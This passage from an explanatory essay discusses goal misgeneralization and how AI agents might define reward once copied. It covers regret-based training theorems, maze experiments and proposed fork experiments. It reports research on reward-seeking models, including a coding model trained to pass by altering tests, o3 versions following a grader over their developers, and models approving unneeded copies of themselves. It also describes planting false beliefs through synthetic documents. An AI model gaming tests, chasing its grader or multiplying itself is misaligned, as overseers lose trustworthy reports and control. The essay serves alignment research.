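If the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than C:

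$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta)<\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C$$

Most mazes with the cheese far from the corner are of this kind.

The two goals play different roles here, because the only thing that matters is whether pursuing the proxy lowers the agent's true reward. If engineers want a copied agent to follow the causal criterion and worry that it will follow the register criterion, they need episodes in which raising the number in register A lowers the agent's reward on its own machine.

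### Two theorems

Suppose a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so suppose it stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, one of the policies at which training could stop is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and does badly on the true goal there:

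$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})<\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C$$

Λ_deploy is the distribution of levels in deployment. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, training could stop at this policy. If β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows only that this failure can happen, because it doesn't account for inductive bias, which might lead the agent to the true goal anyway.

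The second theorem concerns regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy for a level:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest expected regret when an adversary picks the levels that make its regret highest. Any policy within ε of this minimum satisfies

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)\ge\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon$$

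for every distribution Λ over the available levels. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle act perfectly in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε even in its worst level. In the example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, where the proxy-seeking policy can lose more than 0.5, and training could not stop at 0.02.

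### Mice, dishes and rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. The proxy for the cheese was the corner in the first game and a dish on which the cheese usually lay in the second. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game.

Under ordinary training, which samples levels from a fixed distribution, agents pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing in the corner and keys-and-chests games, or about 1% in the dish game. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough. Training for longer helped only a little. In the dish game, with very few distinguishing levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million steps.

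The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and train on them more often. One of them also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner game, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When given the exact best return for each level, the editing method succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But exact values are rarely available. When the method had to estimate the best return from the agent's past successes, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game, because the agent seldom happened to get a high return in the distinguishing levels.

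Inductive bias affected how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needed. In the dish game, the agent's input normally had six layers marking the dish and only one marking the cheese. When each had one layer, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the wrong goal when distinguishing levels were rare. Similarly, if a copied agent can easily see signs of success on its own machine but can hardly detect register A, engineers might need far fewer episodes to teach it the causal criterion than the register criterion.

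### When the share is exactly zero

Before any copying, no episode distinguishes the register, lineage and causal criteria. The first theorem then applies even when ε is zero, so perfect training does not ensure that the agent learns the intended criterion.

Methods that only find and replay rare distinguishing levels also fail when there are none to replay. The editing method failed too when its edits could move walls but could not make a non-distinguishing level distinguishing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that put the cheese anywhere in the maze, the method prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal, even though the original training levels included no distinguishing ones.

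For an agent on machine A, the corresponding edit would add a second machine and copy the agent to it. Rearranging the tasks on A cannot do this. The second theorem's guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can choose, so it helps only if some of those levels include copying.

The method also assumes that the reward signal reliably favours the true goal in levels where the possible goals lead to different behaviour. The designers of a maze can provide this signal because they know they want the mouse to reach the cheese wherever it is. Engineers who have never considered what a copy of the agent should pursue must choose a definition before they can train for it.

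### Training episodes with copying in them

Some researchers have already trained agents in episodes that include copying. Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues (2023), in *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took their problem from wireless networks, which sometimes send several copies of a message so that at least one arrives. Their agent has to cross one of three bridges and can first copy itself, up to a total of three. Every copy adds to the cost, but a second successful crossing earns nothing extra. In slightly simplified notation, the return for agent i is

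$$G_i=\sum_{j}\big(c_j+\gamma G^{c}_{j}\big)+\max_{j}\big(s_j+\gamma G^{s}_{j}\big)$$

where j runs over the copies made from i, c_j is a copy's cost (a negative number), s_j is its reward for success, and the two G terms on the right are the future costs and successes of that copy. The agent learned to send one copy when its movements were reliable and usually more when they were not. When a random bridge was broken in each episode, it spread its copies over different bridges.

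This return is a form of the lineage criterion that counts only the best result among the copies, not the sum or average, and this affects what an agent should do. In an example from the paper, a stable option yields 10 on average with little variation, and a noisy one yields 5 on average with much more variation. Two copies total 20 if both take the stable option and 10 if both take the noisy one. If only the better result counts, they score about 11 with the stable option and about 22 with the noisy one.

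Wolfe and colleagues did not try to separate the lineage criterion from the register or causal criteria. An experiment to do so would have to vary three things independently: the number in the original register, the signal that updates the copy, and the rewards its relatives receive. The design below is a proposal.

Engineers would train an agent on A, then fork it partway through an episode, with one copy staying on A and the other starting on B. From then on, the copy on A would receive its score from a new location, while register A would keep running but hold a number that no agent receives. Only the copy on B would have a decision to make. It would know where it is and choose among three actions.

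| Action | Number in register A | Score for the copy on B | Score for the copy on A | Total for both copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| L | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| M | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

If B's score is the signal that updates the copy on B, the best choice is K under the register criterion, L under the causal criterion and M under the lineage criterion. A single choice by a frozen copy would then be evidence about all three. The effect of training on these episodes, however, depends on which signal the engineers use for the update.

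| Signal used to update the copy on B | Action that training favours | Criteria that recommend this action |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the copy on B | L | Causal |
| Total for both copies | M | Causal and lineage |
| Number in register A | K | Causal and register |

The causal criterion is in every row because it defines the agent's own reward as the signal that reaches and shapes it. Training can penalise an agent for following the register or lineage criterion, but it cannot penalise an agent for pursuing whatever signal updates it, provided the agent knows which signal that is. Højmark and colleagues argue similarly that a model that correctly anticipates its grader earns high reward in any environment, so more varied training data does not penalise reward-seeking in general.

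Engineers who wanted the lineage criterion could therefore train on the total for both copies and still not know whether they had succeeded. To find out, they could tell a copy that the next update will use only its own score, let it choose, and then make no update. An agent following the lineage criterion would still pick M, while one following the causal criterion would switch to L.

The copy must also know which machine it is on. When an agent cannot see its level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only a weaker guarantee, because there may be no single policy that suits every level it could be in. In the earlier choice between X, Y and Z, engineers might train for the causal criterion when the agent can't tell A from B. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret then picks Z five times in six and X otherwise, with a regret of 5/3 on either machine. It never picks Y, the best action for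 a copy on B. An observer might conclude that the training produced an agent that cares about both machines.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Telling a model what its grader rewards is an unreliable way to test it, because the model may not believe the statement, or may recognise the test and do what it thinks the testers want. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, published a method that instead changes a model's beliefs by further training. In contrastive synthetic document finetuning, another language model writes thousands of documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and news articles, that treat a false claim as true. Training on these documents makes the model believe the claim. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the trained model has no such behaviour to imitate.

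The researchers first tried documents about one authority at a time, and found that beliefs about one spread to others. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. They therefore set two authorities against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents imply that the grader G prefers a feature f, such as double quotation marks, and the developer D prefers the alternative, ¬f. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

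$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where R is the rate at which each copy produces f. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the developer has a negative gap.

In the broken-promise test described earlier, the gap between the two copies was 78 percentage points for a version from late in o3's training and 16 points for an earlier version. Both sets of documents made the earlier version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. Comparing either copy with the original model would therefore have been misleading.

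The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks where it could succeed by altering the tests. On short programming problems, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding gaps were 2 and 15 points.

The evidence that reward-seeking grew during training comes from one run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short and simple. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the training extensively before the method worked, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that the model is not a reward-seeker or that the set-up was poor. Models also sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during harder tasks. Finally, the method measures a finetuned model to learn about the original,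 which is valid only if the documents changed nothing else that matters.

These results do not favour any of the four definitions. Meinke, who supervised the project, points out that calling a model a reward-seeker does not specify which concept of reward it has. The 78-point gap could have come from a reward-seeker whose concept of reward was a number in memory, or from one whose concept was whatever would update its weights.

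### Which instance's score does the model follow?

Another proposed test would use the same method to find out whose grader a model follows. Two instances of a model would work on one shared file, each with its own grader, which would score the file for that instance alone. One set of documents would imply that the original instance's grader prefers single quotation marks and the new instance's grader prefers double ones, and the other set would imply the reverse. The researchers would then tell the model which instance it is and have it write part of the file.

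| What the model pursues | Told it is the new instance | Told it is the original |
|---|---|---|
| The score it gets itself | Follows the new instance's grader | Follows the original's grader |
| The score in the original's record | Follows the original's grader | Follows the original's grader |
| The total for both instances | Follows whichever grader awards more points | Follows whichever grader awards more points |
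| Nothing to do with graders | Follows neither | Follows neither |

If both graders awarded the same number of points, a model that wanted the highest total would have no reason to prefer either style, and the last two rows would look alike. So the documents should sometimes imply that the original's grader awards two points and the other awards one, and sometimes the opposite. As in the first experiments, the documents could also change the model's other beliefs. The model might infer that the developers care most about the instance with the more generous grader, and follow that grader to please them.

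In the closest published study, Hao and Ho changed what "I" meant to a model but not which instance a grader scored. They trained each version with only one random seed and had it choose between options in hypothetical scenarios. Their method would combine well with one that changes which instance is scored. If teaching a model that it is its weights made it switch from its own grader to the more generous one, that would be the first direct evidence that a model's self-concept determines whose reward it pursues.

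### What remains after each test

If a forked agent always chose M, that would rule out the register criterion. It would also rule out the causal criterion if B's score were the training signal. But the agent might choose M because it sums its copies' rewards, averages them, or sums the rewards of everything with its weights. These definitions all lead to the same choice when exactly two copies are running and both were made by forking.

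Letting an agent create copies of itself could show whether it sums reward across copies or averages it. Suppose two copies score 5 each and the agent can create a third that would score 2. The total would rise from 10 to 12 and the average would fall from 5 to 4, so an agent that sums would make the copy and one that averages would not. Hao and Ho asked their models a related question, whether to approve an extra copy that brought no benefit to the task. The original models approved 15% of the time, the versions trained to identify with their weights 53%, and the versions trained to identify with one running process 24%. No score depended on the answer, so these results can't show whether the models sum or average. Another test could show whether an agent counts the reward of only its descendants or of every instance with the same weights. Engineers could start an instance from a saved file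 that predates the agent's present memory and see whether the agent counts that instance's reward.

This process has no natural end. If each kind of episode offers two actions, ten kinds can sort the possible definitions into at most 1,024 groups. There are infinitely many definitions, so at least one group must contain infinitely many that the episodes don't separate. Most of these are grue-like, as the switching rule was, but some are ordinary, like the sum and the average.

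Engineers don't need episodes that separate every definition, only ones that cover the ways they expect to copy the agent, which are easier to list than the definitions. For example, if they will never run more than two copies, it makes no difference whether the agent sums or averages the copies' rewards.

### Writing the definition down

If an agent plans by calculating a formula, as Orseau's does, writing the chosen definition into its objective means that inductive bias no longer chooses between a sum over copies and a single slot. The formula still depends on what counts as a copy. In the bridge experiments, the program numbers each new copy and tracks which agent it came from. In a data centre, someone would have to decide whether to count an agent restored from a backup, or one that received only half of the original's memory.

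A reward formula affects a trained network only through the numbers used in its updates. Without copying, Wolfe and colleagues' formula reduces to the ordinary return, just as Orseau's formulas did with one slot. The updates would therefore be the same whichever definition the designers had written. In CoinRun, the reward was unambiguously for reaching the coin, but the agents still ran to the end of the level.

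Engineers can also give a language model a definition in words, as Hao and Ho did. One of their definitions identifies the self with the model's weights, so any change to the parameter values produces a different individual. If engineers trained the copy on B for one more step, the agent on A would no longer count it as itself. Another identifies the self with the model family, which includes later versions but also every other finetuned version of the same model, whatever its purpose. When asked "is it you?" about an identical deployment, models trained on the family definition said yes only 39% of the time. Hao and Ho found that those that said no typically meant that both deployments were parts of one self.
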